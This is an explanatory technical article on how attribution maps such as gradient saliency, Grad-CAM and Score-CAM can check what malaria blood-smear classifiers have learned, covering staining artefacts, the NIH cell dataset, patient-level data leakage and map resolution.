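# Attribution maps as a check on what malaria image classifiers have learned

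## Blood smears, malaria parasites and the classifiers trained on them

Parasites of the genus *Plasmodium* cause malaria by multiplying inside red blood cells. The standard laboratory test is still to stain a drop of the patient's blood and look for the parasites under a microscope, which takes time and a trained microscopist. Many research groups have therefore trained image classifiers, mostly convolutional neural networks, to sort photographs of single red cells into infected and uninfected.

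In *Understanding the learned behavior of customized convolutional neural networks*, Rajaraman, Silamut and colleagues (2018) tested six convolutional neural networks on cells from patients whose data had not been used in training. The networks labelled between 92 and 95 per cent of the cells correctly. This high accuracy does not show whether a network responds to the parasite or to something else that tends to occur with infected cells in one collection of slides, such as a shade of stain.

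An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image for its contribution to a model's prediction. Researchers often use these maps to check what a classifier has learned, usually by laying the map over the photograph as a heat map and looking at whether the bright area falls on the parasite. Judging this takes some knowledge of what a parasite looks like, what else looks like one, and how the photographs were cropped and labelled.

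### Making and reading a thin smear

Microscopists make two kinds of blood smear, or blood film. The thick film is a spot of blood many cells deep. Water in the stain dissolves the haemoglobin out of the red cells, which destroys them but leaves the parasites concentrated and easy to find. The thin film is a single layer of intact cells. Under the World Health Organization's standard procedure, *Microscopy examination of thick and thin blood films* (2016), microscopists search at least 100 fields of the thick film before reporting that it has no parasites, and use the thin film to confirm the species.

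Single-cell classifiers need thin films because individual cells can be cropped only from those. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2024), in *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, object that diagnosis on thin films, common in machine-learning papers, runs contrary to clinical practice. That is a fair objection about usefulness, but thin films are convenient for the narrower question of what a network has learned, since the parasite is clearly visible inside a cell with a definite outline.

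To make a thin blood film, a technician puts a small drop of blood on a glass slide, touches it with the edge of a second slide so that the blood runs along that edge, and pushes the second slide forward at an angle of 45 degrees. The film dries in air and is then fixed with methanol, so that the red cells keep their haemoglobin when the water-based stain is applied. The preferred stain is Giemsa, a mixture of eosin, which colours the parasite's nucleus red to reddish purple, and methylene blue, which colours its cytoplasm blue. WHO's *Giemsa staining of malaria blood films* (2016) specifies 8 to 10 minutes in a 10 per cent solution or 45 to 60 minutes in a 3 per cent one, with the water buffered to pH 7.2. The microscopist reads the film near its thin, feathered end, where the cells overlap little, through a 100× oil-immersion lens and usually a 10× eyepiece.

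### What an infected cell looks like

Under that lens, a healthy red cell is a pale greyish to light-pink disc about 7.5 micrometres across, with no nucleus. *Basic Malaria Microscopy*, WHO's 2010 manual for trainees, contains a key for deciding whether an object is a parasite. The trainee first checks for a red dot of chromatin (stained nuclear material) with blue cytoplasm attached. An object without this combination, such as a dot alone, is not counted as a parasite; if the combination is present, the trainee goes on to check size and shape. But Delahunt and colleagues point out that after drug treatment the youngest parasites often lose their visible cytoplasm and appear in thick films as dark round dots, very like a common kind of debris.

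*Plasmodium falciparum* causes most severe malaria and most malaria deaths. Its youngest stage in the blood is the ring, a thin loop of blue cytoplasm around a clear space, with one or two chromatin dots. According to *Malaria*, a reference page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the ring's diameter is on average a fifth of the red cell's. The infected cell does not usually swell, it may hold several rings, and a ring may lie flat against the cell's edge. A fifth of the diameter is about a twenty-fifth of the area, so about 96 per cent of a typical infected cell is not parasite. A map's bright spot is therefore informative when it lands on the ring, but the rest of the cell is a large area in which a classifier could find other cues.

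As a parasite grows, it digests haemoglobin and leaves grains of haemozoin, a pigment that does not stain and ranges from golden brown to almost black. The mature trophozoite, the growing stage that follows the ring, has compact cytoplasm and dark pigment. The schizont is a parasite that has divided into 8 to 24 daughter parasites, with the pigment clumped in one mass. It fills about two thirds of the red cell. The gametocyte, the sexual stage, is a crescent about one and a half times as long as a red cell is wide.

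Blood from a finger or a vein seldom contains trophozoites or schizonts of *P. falciparum*. According to CDC's bench guide *Laboratory diagnosis of malaria*, a microscopist typically sees only rings and gametocytes unless the blood stood for a while before the smear was made. Young rings usually contain no haemozoin yet, according to the US Army course text *Plasmodium species*. So in most infected cells of this species, only the chromatin dot and the ring of cytoplasm are there to find. A claim that a network has detected haemozoin deserves some suspicion unless the cell plainly holds a later stage.

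### What can mislead

Many other things on a slide take up the same dyes. The platelet, a small cell fragment involved in clotting, may be the most confusing because it has fine red granules on a bluish background, the same two colours as the parasite. To and Villatoro warn in *Malaria*, a laboratory textbook chapter, that a platelet lying on top of a red cell can be mistaken for a ring-stage parasite.

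Giemsa stain can leave deposits on a blood smear. A metallic green scum forms on the surface of the solution and sticks to the film if the technician pours the stain straight off. Shaking the stock bottle stirs up precipitate, which then settles on the cells. Dust, stain crystals, bacteria, fungal spores and scratches in the glass also clutter the slide. Precipitate lies in a different plane of focus from the cells, as a photograph in *Infection mimics* on the veterinary pathology site eClinpath illustrates, so a microscopist can detect it by turning the focus knob. A classifier can't refocus because it receives only a photograph, which records one focal plane.

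Errors can also arise when software finds each cell in the photograph and crops it for the network. If the outline is too wide, the crop includes part of a neighbouring cell. Rajaraman and colleagues show an uninfected cell whose crop extended into the infected cell beside it. Their network classified it as infected, quite possibly because it responded to a real parasite in that neighbour. If the outline is too tight, it can cut off the parasite, and a ring flattened against the cell's edge is most at risk. Rajaraman and colleagues blame poor segmentation for three infected cells that their network missed. A network can also learn to use the outline itself if the outlines of infected and uninfected crops differ on average.

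Overall colour is easy to overlook because it isn't a distinct object in the image. *Basic Malaria Microscopy* shows how a parasite looks after staining at pH 6.4, 6.8, 7.2 and 7.6, and warns that staining varies widely without a stable pH. Lamps and cameras vary too. In *Automated detection and staging of malaria parasites from cytological smears*, Davidson, Andradi-Brown and colleagues (2021) gathered images from six research centres that had all followed the same staining protocol, but the images still differed in stain and lighting. They also criticise datasets of single, pre-cropped cells for neglecting how dust, debris, stain deposits and neighbouring cells affect detection.

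An artefact is an image feature that comes from staining, imaging or segmentation rather than from infection. It can cause an error on one cell, as the neighbour did. It can also correlate with the label across a whole collection, and the network can then learn it as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not the sign of disease the model is meant to use. Because a shortcut raises accuracy on that collection, accuracy scores from the same collection will not expose it.

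### The NIH cell images

Whether an artefact can become a shortcut depends on how the image collection was assembled. Most malaria studies with attribution maps use the same one, a public set of 27,558 cell crops from the National Library of Medicine (NLM), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Rajaraman and colleagues describe its origin. Giemsa-stained thin smears came from 150 patients with *P. falciparum* and 50 healthy people at Chittagong Medical College Hospital in Bangladesh, where staff photographed them with a smartphone attached to an ordinary microscope. An expert slide reader at the Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit in Bangkok labelled the images by hand. An algorithm then detected, outlined and cut out each cell, producing 13,779 infected and 13,779 uninfected crops. NLM's download page, *Malaria Data*, instead lists 148 infected and 45 uninfected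 patients for the thin smears.

The uninfected half usefully includes cells with stain impurities and other objects that are not parasites, so a network that treated every dark speck as a parasite would misclassify some of these cells. How well this guards against such a shortcut depends on how many uninfected crops contain specks and how closely the specks resemble ring-stage parasites. The crops have only two labels, infected and uninfected. NLM lists many more for the full smear photographs, including debris, stain precipitation, platelet, bacteria, air bubble and "unclear", so a researcher who wants to know how a network handles platelets has to find them in those photographs.

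Wilm, Rivera Monroy and colleagues (2025) reworked the annotations of those full photographs, five per patient, in *A COCO-Formatted Instance-Level Dataset for Plasmodium Falciparum Detection in Giemsa-Stained Blood Smears*. They found clearly visible cells near the image borders that nobody had labelled. To the best of their knowledge, a single expert did the original labelling, so one person's habits may affect all the labels. It is hard to know how much this matters for deciding whether a cell is infected. When ten malaria researchers labelled cells for Davidson and colleagues, they agreed unanimously only 60 per cent of the time, but they disagreed mostly about where one parasite stage ends and the next begins.

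The even split between classes in the NIH images is artificial. From the counts that Wilm and colleagues give, about 4 in every 100 labelled red cells in the full photographs are infected, and many patients carry far fewer parasites. Delahunt and colleagues calculate that at 100 parasites per microlitre of blood, there are 50,000 uninfected red cells for each parasite. A network that misreads one uninfected cell in a thousand would look very accurate on the NIH images but would raise fifty false alarms per parasite in that patient, so even artefacts that rarely cause errors are worth finding.

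Healthy patients can supply only uninfected crops, so anything peculiar to their slides, such as a fresh batch of stain or a different lamp setting, would predict "uninfected" even though it has nothing to do with parasites. NLM publishes files that match each crop to its patient, so researchers can avoid putting the same patient's cells in both the training and test data.

### The networks

A convolutional neural network is a chain of layers that turns an image into a few numbers. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 pixels. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. Deeper layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, and pooling steps in between keep only the largest value in each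 small block. Deeper filters therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on labelled examples, so the network can learn to use anything in the images that reduces that error. Rajaraman and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their best network acted as colour detectors, which they connected with variation in the stain.

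The grid of values that one filter produces is its feature map. For filter *k*, with weights *w* and a constant *b*, the value at row *i* and column *j* is

f_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(u, v, c) · x(i+u, j+v, c)),

where *x* is the layer's input, *u* and *v* run over the filter's grid and *c* runs over the input's channels (red, green and blue in the first layer). Taking the maximum with zero discards negative sums. A feature map keeps the layout of the image, so a high value in its upper left corner means that the pattern is in the upper left of the cell. It also gets coarser with depth. In VGG-16, a widely used network with 16 layers of weights, an image of 224 by 224 pixels arrives at the deepest convolutional layer as maps of 14 by 14, one value for every 16 pixels. If the cell fills the frame, a ring spans about 45 pixels, or three of those values. That is enough to locate the ring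 and hardly enough to tell its dot from its loop.

At the end the network combines its feature maps into one number per class, the class score. Here there are two, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns them into a probability:

p(infected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_infected − s_uninfected))).

The classifier's prediction depends only on the difference between the class scores. An attribution map usually starts from one class's score and divides credit for it among the image's pixels or regions. The uninfected class also has a score, so a map can be made for it too, although no particular spot in a healthy cell shows that the cell is healthy.

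Rajaraman and colleagues use "customised" to describe a published network design with new final layers and no prior training. They took five architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Xception, Inception-V3 and DenseNet-121), kept the layers before the final fully connected ones, and added a layer that averages each feature map to a single number, followed by a small classifier for the two classes. Their sixth network was a simple one of their own with three convolutional layers. The common alternative is to start from weights trained on everyday photographs, as Davidson and colleagues did. A customised network learns all its filters from the cell images alone, including their stain and crop edges.

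### Three claims that a map may support

Rajaraman and colleagues concluded from their maps that the network had "learned task-specific features and not the surrounding context". That sentence combines three claims that need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that the model responds to the part of the image where the parasite is. A map can provide direct evidence about this if it reflects what the model's output depends on and someone has marked the parasite independently. The claim applies only to infected cells, since uninfected cells contain no parasite. Even in infected cells, the relevant area can extend beyond the parasite. Maurer's clefts, coarse dots that sometimes appear elsewhere in a cell with an older ring-stage parasite, are also a sign of infection, so a map can correctly highlight them.

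A stronger claim is that the model responds there to the parasite's own signs, the chromatin dot joined to blue cytoplasm. A map that highlights the parasite doesn't establish this, because "any dark purple speck" and "a dot with a ring attached" pick out much the same pixels in most infected cells. The two rules give different answers on an uninfected red cell with a platelet or a stain deposit on it, so testing the model on such cells can help show which rule it follows.

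The strongest claim is that nothing except the parasite affects the prediction. A heat map is poorly suited to proving this, because a cue spread thinly over the whole cell, such as the tint of the stain, can shift the class score without producing a bright spot anywhere. Testing the claim requires changing the tint, the background or the outline of the crop while leaving the parasite unchanged, and checking whether the prediction changes.

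## Separating patients before training

Cells on the same slide share a batch of stain, lighting and a camera, so two cells from one patient look alike in ways that have nothing to do with malaria. If a researcher shuffles the NIH cell images and sets a fifth of them aside for testing, nearly every patient will have cells in both the training and test sets. The 200 people in the dataset supplied about 138 images each on average, so for a typical test cell, the training set contains about 110 cells from the same person.

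Placing crops from the same patient in both the training and test sets is a form of data leakage. The network gets information about the test cases during training, so its test score is higher than it would be on new patients. Patients differ in how many of their crops are infected, so a network that recognises a slide by its tint can use the tint as a shortcut to guess the label. The network can also learn where a healthy cell's colour ends and a parasite's begins on a particular slide, such as one that came out too blue. It then does respond to the parasite, but only after training on other crops from that slide, which it would not have for a new patient in a clinic.

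An attribution map can't show how a network would treat an unfamiliar slide, because it covers only a single image. The map of a test cell from a familiar slide may highlight the parasite even if the network fails on the next patient's blood. The split has to come before any map because it also affects which network gets mapped. Researchers usually pick a design, and decide when to stop training it, by its accuracy on a validation set, a batch of cells held back for such decisions. If those cells come from the training slides, the choice favours networks that have learned the slides.

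### The same network under two splits

Rajaraman and colleagues measured the effect in 2018. They divided the patients into five groups, trained each network on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test set. For comparison, they repeated the test with all the patients' cells mixed. Their VGG-16 network labelled 98.9 per cent of cells correctly with the cells mixed and 95.1 per cent with the patients kept apart, an increase from about 300 wrong cells to about 1,350 over the whole collection. Missed infections rose most, from 0.8 to 5.4 per cent of infected cells, while false alarms rose from 1.2 to 4.3 per cent of uninfected ones.

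How the network compared with earlier work also depended on the split. It beat all six earlier results that Rajaraman and colleagues listed, the best of which was 98.1 per cent, when cells were split without regard to patient, but it fell below four of them when patients were kept apart. None of the deep-learning studies that produced those earlier results had reported accuracy with patients kept apart.

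Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues (2018) found a similar drop in a companion study on the same cells, *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection*. They took a ResNet-50 network already trained on everyday photographs, left its filters unchanged, and trained only a small classifier on the filters' output. It scored 98.6 per cent when cells from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, and 95.9 per cent when no patient appeared in both. The filters had never adapted to blood smears, so the small classifier alone was enough to benefit from slides already seen in training.

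In the VGG-16 study, the researchers wrote that the drop in accuracy "may be attributed to the staining variations between patients", and they suggested collecting more stain colours or normalising the colour of the images. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by changing the stain while leaving the cells alone. Patients also differ in the age of their parasites, the sharpness of the photographs and how well the algorithm outlined their cells, and any of these could lower accuracy on new patients. An unlucky choice of test patients probably doesn't explain the drop, because the VGG-16 network's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points across the five groups.

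The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network used a shortcut. A network that responded only to parasites would still do worse if the parasites on new slides were paler than those it had trained on.

### Eight networks retrained

In *MalariaNet*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Hou, He and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight networks. They designed one of these, also called MalariaNet, with about 21,000 weights so that it would fit on a cheap microcontroller. The first version of their study used random splits, and they spend much of the preprint retracting the conclusions they drew from those splits.

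Hou and colleagues trained every network under both splits, three times each with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in splitting and training). In the stricter split, about 140 slides went to training, 30 to validation and 30 to testing. The table gives their average accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign.

| Network | Cells mixed | Slides kept apart | Drop (points) |
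|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.15 | 95.90 ± 1.19 | 0.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.90 | 96.51 ± 0.51 | 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 97.22 | 96.75 ± 0.60 | 0.47 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 97.37 | 96.13 ± 0.80 | 1.24 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 97.58 | 96.56 ± 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 96.69 | 95.83 ± 0.71 | 0.86 |
| SingleStream | 96.28 | 95.37 ± 1.16 | 0.91 |
| MalariaNet | 97.06 | 95.61 ± 1.02 | 1.45 |

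All eight networks lost accuracy. Hou and colleagues base their argument on this consistency, not on the size of any one drop, and they acknowledge that the eight results are not independent because every network used the same slides. They describe MalariaNet's drop as within the noise between seeds. This slightly understates the drop, since 1.45 is more than the standard deviation of 1.02. Half of the drops in the table exceed their own standard deviations, although three seeds per network is very few.

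The first three networks in the table, which had the smallest drops, started from weights trained on everyday photographs. When Hou and colleagues retrained them from scratch, the drop grew to 0.75 points for ResNet-18 and 0.97 for MobileNetV2 but barely changed for EfficientNet-B0, at 0.56. Pretraining seems to reduce the effect of slide leakage in only some designs.

Keeping slides apart also weakened the claims about MalariaNet's design, which is more worrying than the lost accuracy. With cells mixed, the network appeared to match MobileNetV2, which is a hundred times its size, but it trailed by almost a point once slides were kept apart. Hou and colleagues had also run four ablations, each time removing or simplifying one part of the network and retraining it to measure that part's contribution. With cells mixed, the full design outscored the reduced versions by 0.37 to 0.78 points, and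 gains like these are routinely used to justify a new module. With slides apart, the differences ranged from a gain of 0.24 points to a loss of 0.08, all far smaller than the noise between seeds. The network did as well without the module designed specifically to pick out the colours of Giemsa stain.

Hou and colleagues tested the standard MalariaNet and a version with a different final classifier on a separate collection of *Plasmodium vivax* images. After training with cells mixed, the new version scored 70.8 per cent and the standard one 63.8 per cent, a gain they had at first presented as a contribution. After training with slides kept apart, the new version scored 55.0 per cent and the standard one 53.2 per cent, with standard deviations above 5 points, and the new version did worse on one of the seeds.

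Hou and colleagues also call this gain a leakage artefact, but neither split put any of the *P. vivax* images in the training data, so leakage is an odd name for it. A random split draws training cells from all 200 slides, while the stricter split draws them from about 140, so the stricter split's training data also has less variety in stain. This may partly explain why both versions lost more than 10 points on the outside images. The same confound affects the drops on the NIH images in both 2018 and 2026. A cleaner experiment would train on one set of patients, then test on unused cells from those patients and on cells from new ones.

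Both 2018 studies had already quantified slide leakage on this collection, although Hou and colleagues believed nobody had. The 2018 studies found larger drops, of 3.8 and 2.7 points. This may be partly because Hou and colleagues randomly altered the colours of their training images, which makes a slide's tint less useful to the network. The 2018 papers don't describe doing this.

The preprint also contains attribution maps of infected cells, from networks trained on cells that had not been separated by patient. Hou and colleagues rightly state that these maps support no claim.

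### Fifty donors with only one label

Separating patients removes cues peculiar to one slide but not cues that many slides share. The NIH images could easily contain a shared cue, because 50 of the 200 people were healthy.

Kunwar and Dangol (2026), in *Towards Transparent Diagnostics*, describe all 200 slides as containing both infected and uninfected cells. That is unlikely for slides from healthy donors, and the National Library of Medicine's account of its patient-to-cell files contradicts it. The file for infected cells has 151 entries for 150 infected patients, because staff read one patient's slide on two microscopes. The file for uninfected cells has 201 entries, which are the same 151 plus the 50 healthy donors. Healthy donors therefore supply only uninfected cells, while infected patients supply cells of both classes.

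If everyone contributed the same number of crops, the healthy donors would account for a quarter of all crops and half of the uninfected ones. A network that could not detect parasites but could distinguish a donor's slide from a patient's could then label every donor's cell uninfected and every patient's cell infected, and it would be right 75 per cent of the time. The true figure depends on how many crops each donor supplied, which a researcher can count from the files.

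Such a cue can still help the network after a patient-level split if the donors' slides look alike. A tint found on only one donor's slide is no help once that donor is in the test set. But if staff stained or photographed all the donors' slides in one session, the shared tint would work just as well on donors left out of training. Neither Rajaraman and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested for this. A researcher could use the image file names to check whether the donors' slides cluster on particular days, since the National Library of Medicine's example, `C33P1thinF_IMG_20150619_114756a_cell_179.png`, appears to include the date and time of the photograph.

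Another check is to compute the false-alarm rate separately for uninfected cells from donors and from infected patients. A network that relies on slide colour should raise more false alarms on the patients' cells. So should a network that correctly finds parasites the labeller missed, because only the patients' slides contain parasites. Someone has to look at the cells to distinguish the two cases. A stricter option is to train and test on the 150 infected patients alone, since their slides supply both infected and uninfected cells. This removes the donor cue entirely, but it excludes a quarter of the people and leaves the classes unbalanced. Slide colour could still be a weaker cue if heavily infected patients' slides happen to be similar in colour, and only experiments that change the stain itself can rule this out.

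### Wrong labels and repeated cells

*Malaria dataset (thin blood smear, updated)* is a 2020 re-release of the NIH cell images on the data-sharing site IEEE DataPort, made because "a relatively large proportion of images was mislabeled". Michael Delves rechecked the images and sorted them into five folders: parasitised, uninfected, bad segmentation, unsure and weird.

The description gives no count of the errors, but even a small proportion would make the accuracies above harder to interpret. If more than 1.1 per cent of the labels are wrong, a network that agrees with 98.9 per cent of them must be reproducing some of the mistakes. This could happen even if the training and test sets shared no slides, since a parasite too faint for the expert to see may also be too faint for the network to detect. But a random split can put cells from one slide in both sets, so the network could also have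 learned from similar mistakes on the same slide.

Wrong labels also make attribution maps harder to interpret. If an infected cell is labelled "uninfected", a map that highlights the parasite looks like a failure. If the labeller mistook a stain deposit for a parasite, a network that learned the same mistake looks correct. Delves is only one more reader, so where his label differs from the original, it is safer to treat the cell as uncertain than to assume he was right.

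Repeated cells are a related problem. Staff read one patient's slide on two microscopes, so some of that patient's cells may be in the collection twice. Overlapping crops can also show the same parasite twice under opposite labels, as could happen with the uninfected cell whose crop included part of its infected neighbour. A random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Grouping by patient keeps the copies together, provided that the two entries for the patient whose slide was read twice are treated as one person.

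### Making the split

The first step is to work out which patient each crop came from. In *Automated Malaria Ring Form Classification in Blood Smear Images* (2026), researchers at Walailak University in Thailand split the NIH images at random because, they said, the dataset had no patient or slide identifiers. They reported 97 per cent accuracy, although their introduction notes that splitting by patient usually gives more conservative estimates. The file names do in fact contain patient identifiers. Hou and colleagues grouped cells by the number after the initial C, which they could read in every name. This produced 200 groups, matching the number of people. A longer code that adds the P-number was readable in only 86.5 per cent of names, so a script that relies on it could drop or misplace the rest.

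The next step is to check for duplicates and wrong labels, before anyone assigns patients to training or testing. A program can find identical files quickly, but finding near-identical crops requires comparing the images themselves. A match between two supposedly different patients suggests an error in the identifiers, and the safest response is to merge the two groups. The 2020 re-release can be used to check the label of every cell. It makes sense to resolve doubtful cells at this stage, because a researcher who removes them after looking at the network's errors will tend to remove the ones it misclassified.

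All of a patient's cells then go into the same set, whether training, validation or testing, and healthy donors are spread across the three in proportion. Several different splits are better than one, because precision depends more on the number of patients than on the number of cells. Hou and colleagues' test sets held between 3,320 and 4,719 cells but only 30 slides each. If every cell counted as an independent case, the uncertainty on MalariaNet's 95.61 per cent would be about 0.6 points either way, but the standard deviation between seeds was already 1.02 points.

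A study should report accuracy under both a patient-level split and a random split, and list the test patients. The patient-level figure is the better estimate of accuracy on new patients, and the random-split figure allows comparison with the many papers that report only that. Kunwar and Dangol reported 97.96 per cent on 40 held-out patients, well above MalariaNet's score, but their table of correct and incorrect predictions has 15 fewer uninfected cells than the test set they describe, and the accuracy calculated from it is 97.7 per cent. They also stopped training early, which requires a set of validation cells, but they name no validation patients. If they used the test patients for this, their score is somewhat inflated.

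Researchers should compute attribution maps for the network they trained and selected on data split by patient, using cells from the test patients. These should include uninfected cells from infected patients as well as from healthy donors, because only infected patients' slides contain both infected and uninfected cells under the same stain.

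## How attribution maps are computed

An attribution map is computed from a trained network, an image and one output number to explain. The methods differ in how they divide that number among the parts of the image. Some take derivatives, some combine the network's feature maps, and others alter the image and run the network again. The resulting maps can look similar, but brightness means something different for each method.

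### Choosing the number to explain

An attribution map for a malaria classifier can be computed for the infected class score, the probability of infection, or the difference between the two class scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced gradient saliency for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. When they generated typical images of a class, they used class scores rather than probabilities, because a class can have a high probability just because the other classes have low scores.

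With only two classes, the raw score has a drawback of its own. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so part of the infected score may have no bearing on it. Suppose that a sharp cell edge adds 2 to both scores. A map of the infected score credits the edge, although its effect cancels when the network compares the classes. The difference d = s_infected − s_uninfected doesn't have this problem. The probability p of infection has a closely related gradient:

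∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂d/∂x.

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel, so the gradients of p and d have the same pattern. At p = 0.999 the factor is about 0.001, and the gradient of p can get lost in rounding, which is a practical reason to prefer d. The gradients of the two probabilities are exact negatives of each other, so a map that shows only their absolute size is identical for "infected" and "uninfected", and there is no need to print both.

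### Derivatives at the pixels

Gradient saliency treats the network as if it were linear near the image in question. In a linear model, each pixel's weight shows how strongly it affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but for small changes around an image x₀ its score S is roughly

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σ w_i · (x_i − x₀_i), with w_i = ∂S/∂x_i at x₀.

Software first runs the image through the network, then uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score back to the pixels. This gives one derivative per pixel and colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among the three channels:

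M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂x(i, j, c)|.

The map shows which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly. This sensitivity can differ a lot from how much each pixel contributes to the score. If a chromatin dot is already dark enough to produce a high score, darkening it a little more may change nothing, and the dot will then be faint in the map. Taking absolute values also hides whether a change would raise or lower the score.

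Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes one step of this procedure. The change concerns ReLU, the step in a network that sets negative sums to zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the returning signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the returning signal R is itself negative:

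R_below = R_above if input > 0 and R_above > 0; otherwise R_below = 0.

This rule discards negative influences at every layer, which makes the pictures much cleaner. But Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a true gradient, so it doesn't measure how the score would respond to a change in the image. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel is prominent only if at least one path from it to the output has only active units and positive derivatives. A pixel that matters because it suppresses evidence for the other class can therefore disappear from the picture.

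The cleaner map from guided backpropagation may also depend little on the chosen class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computed guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph containing both animals, and the two maps were nearly the same. This weakness is harder to notice on a crop with one cell.

### Combining the feature maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) works from the deepest convolutional layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed it for networks that average each feature map to a single number and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. With Z grid positions, the score for class *c* is

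s_c = b_c + Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij f_k(i, j),

where b_c is a constant and w_k is the weight that connects feature map *k* to the class. Swapping the order of the sums gives the map:

M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k · f_k(i, j).

The average of M_c over the grid equals the class score without its constant term. CAM therefore shows exactly how much each grid position adds to or subtracts from the score, which no pixel-level derivative does. However, CAM works only with a restricted network design, so Zhou and colleagues removed layers from several standard networks and retrained them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The map then explains the retrained network, which may have learned something different from the original.

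Grad-CAM removes that restriction by taking the weights from gradients. For each feature map, the software computes the derivative of the class score at every grid position and averages these derivatives:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s_c/∂f_k(i, j).

It then adds the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

L_c(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · f_k(i, j)).

On a network that already suits CAM, this gives the CAM map multiplied by a constant, with the negative values removed. A small example with two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, weighted 0.5 and −0.25, shows the effect of removing them.

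| Grid position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Negatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The finished map has one bright corner. The bottom right corner counted against the class, but it looks as empty as the two positions that contributed nothing. In a CAM-style network, the weighted sums add up to the class score before its constant is added, which is 1.5 here. The displayed values add up to 2 because the map shows the −0.5 as zero. If feature map 2 responded to the granules of a platelet, the −0.5 would be a good sign that the network counts them against the class, but the heat map would not show it.

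Selvaraju and colleagues justify removing the negative values with a test of locating objects in everyday photographs, where their error was 59.65 per cent with negatives removed and 74.98 per cent with negatives kept. That supports the step for finding objects, but not necessarily for checking what a classifier relies on. They also describe how to recover the negative values by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the new map has a single value of 0.5 at the bottom right. Both maps then need the same colour scale, or the 0.5 will look as bright as the 2. Keeping the signed sum and colouring positive and negative values differently is simpler.

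Averaging the gradients can also mislead. Suppose the derivatives for feature map 1 are 0.2 at the top left and 0.6 at the other three positions. Their average is 0.5, so Grad-CAM still assigns 2 to the top left corner. But the feature is active only in that corner, and multiplying its activation by the derivative there gives 0.8. In a CAM-style network the derivative is the same at every position, so this error can't arise.

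Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, give an example in which Grad-CAM's weights went wrong. They kept only the part of a photograph that one feature map highlighted, and measured how far the target score rose above that of an empty image. Of three feature maps, the one with the highest Grad-CAM weight produced the smallest rise. Their alternative, Score-CAM, gets its weights from such measurements and needs no gradients. The software enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the network on the result. With H_k for the rescaled map and x_b for a baseline image, the weights are

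S_k = s_c(x · H_k) − s_c(x_b), α_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j).

The final map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, again with negative values removed. The deepest layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps, so computing the final map takes 512 extra runs per image.

In this formula, the baseline's score is the same in every S_k, so it cancels out of the weights. All the weights are positive, so even a feature that lowers the infected score adds a little to the map. If the feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, their weighted sum has no negative values to remove. Wang and colleagues found that a map for "cat" covered both a dog and a cat when they used raw scores, but only the cat when they used softmax values. Their written algorithm, however, specifies raw scores. If a researcher puts probabilities into the formula, the largest weight can be at most 2.7 times the smallest, so the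 map is close to a plain average of the feature maps. Researchers who use Score-CAM should report whether they used raw scores or probabilities.

### What one grid square covers

CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM produce maps with the same grid as the layer they use. On VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid, each square spans 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image, while a typical young ring spans about 45 pixels.

If we assume the ring's chromatin dot is between a quarter and a third as wide as the ring, it spans 11 to 15 pixels, less than the width of one grid square. At that size, the map can mark the square that contains the dot, but it can't show the dot's shape or separate it cleanly from the adjacent cytoplasm. If the dot lies on the corner where four squares meet, the map could highlight all four, an area 32 pixels wide.

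Many other networks have coarser grids. For the same image size, ResNet-50's final grid is 7 by 7, with each square 32 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues blamed GoogLeNet's poor localisation on its 7 by 7 grid and removed layers to reach 14 by 14. Even at 14 by 14, Grad-CAM failed to highlight some thin bicycles in a photograph, and Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the low resolution was the cause.

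Heat maps rarely look this coarse because software enlarges the grid by interpolation. This produces a smooth blob with a well-defined peak, which looks more precise than the 196 numbers behind it. Each number covers a square 16 pixels wide, but because of VGG-16's filters and pooling steps, one value in the deepest layer can depend on a region 196 pixels wide, almost the whole cell. Pixels near the centre of that region usually matter most, but a bright square over the ring doesn't prove that the evidence came from inside the square.

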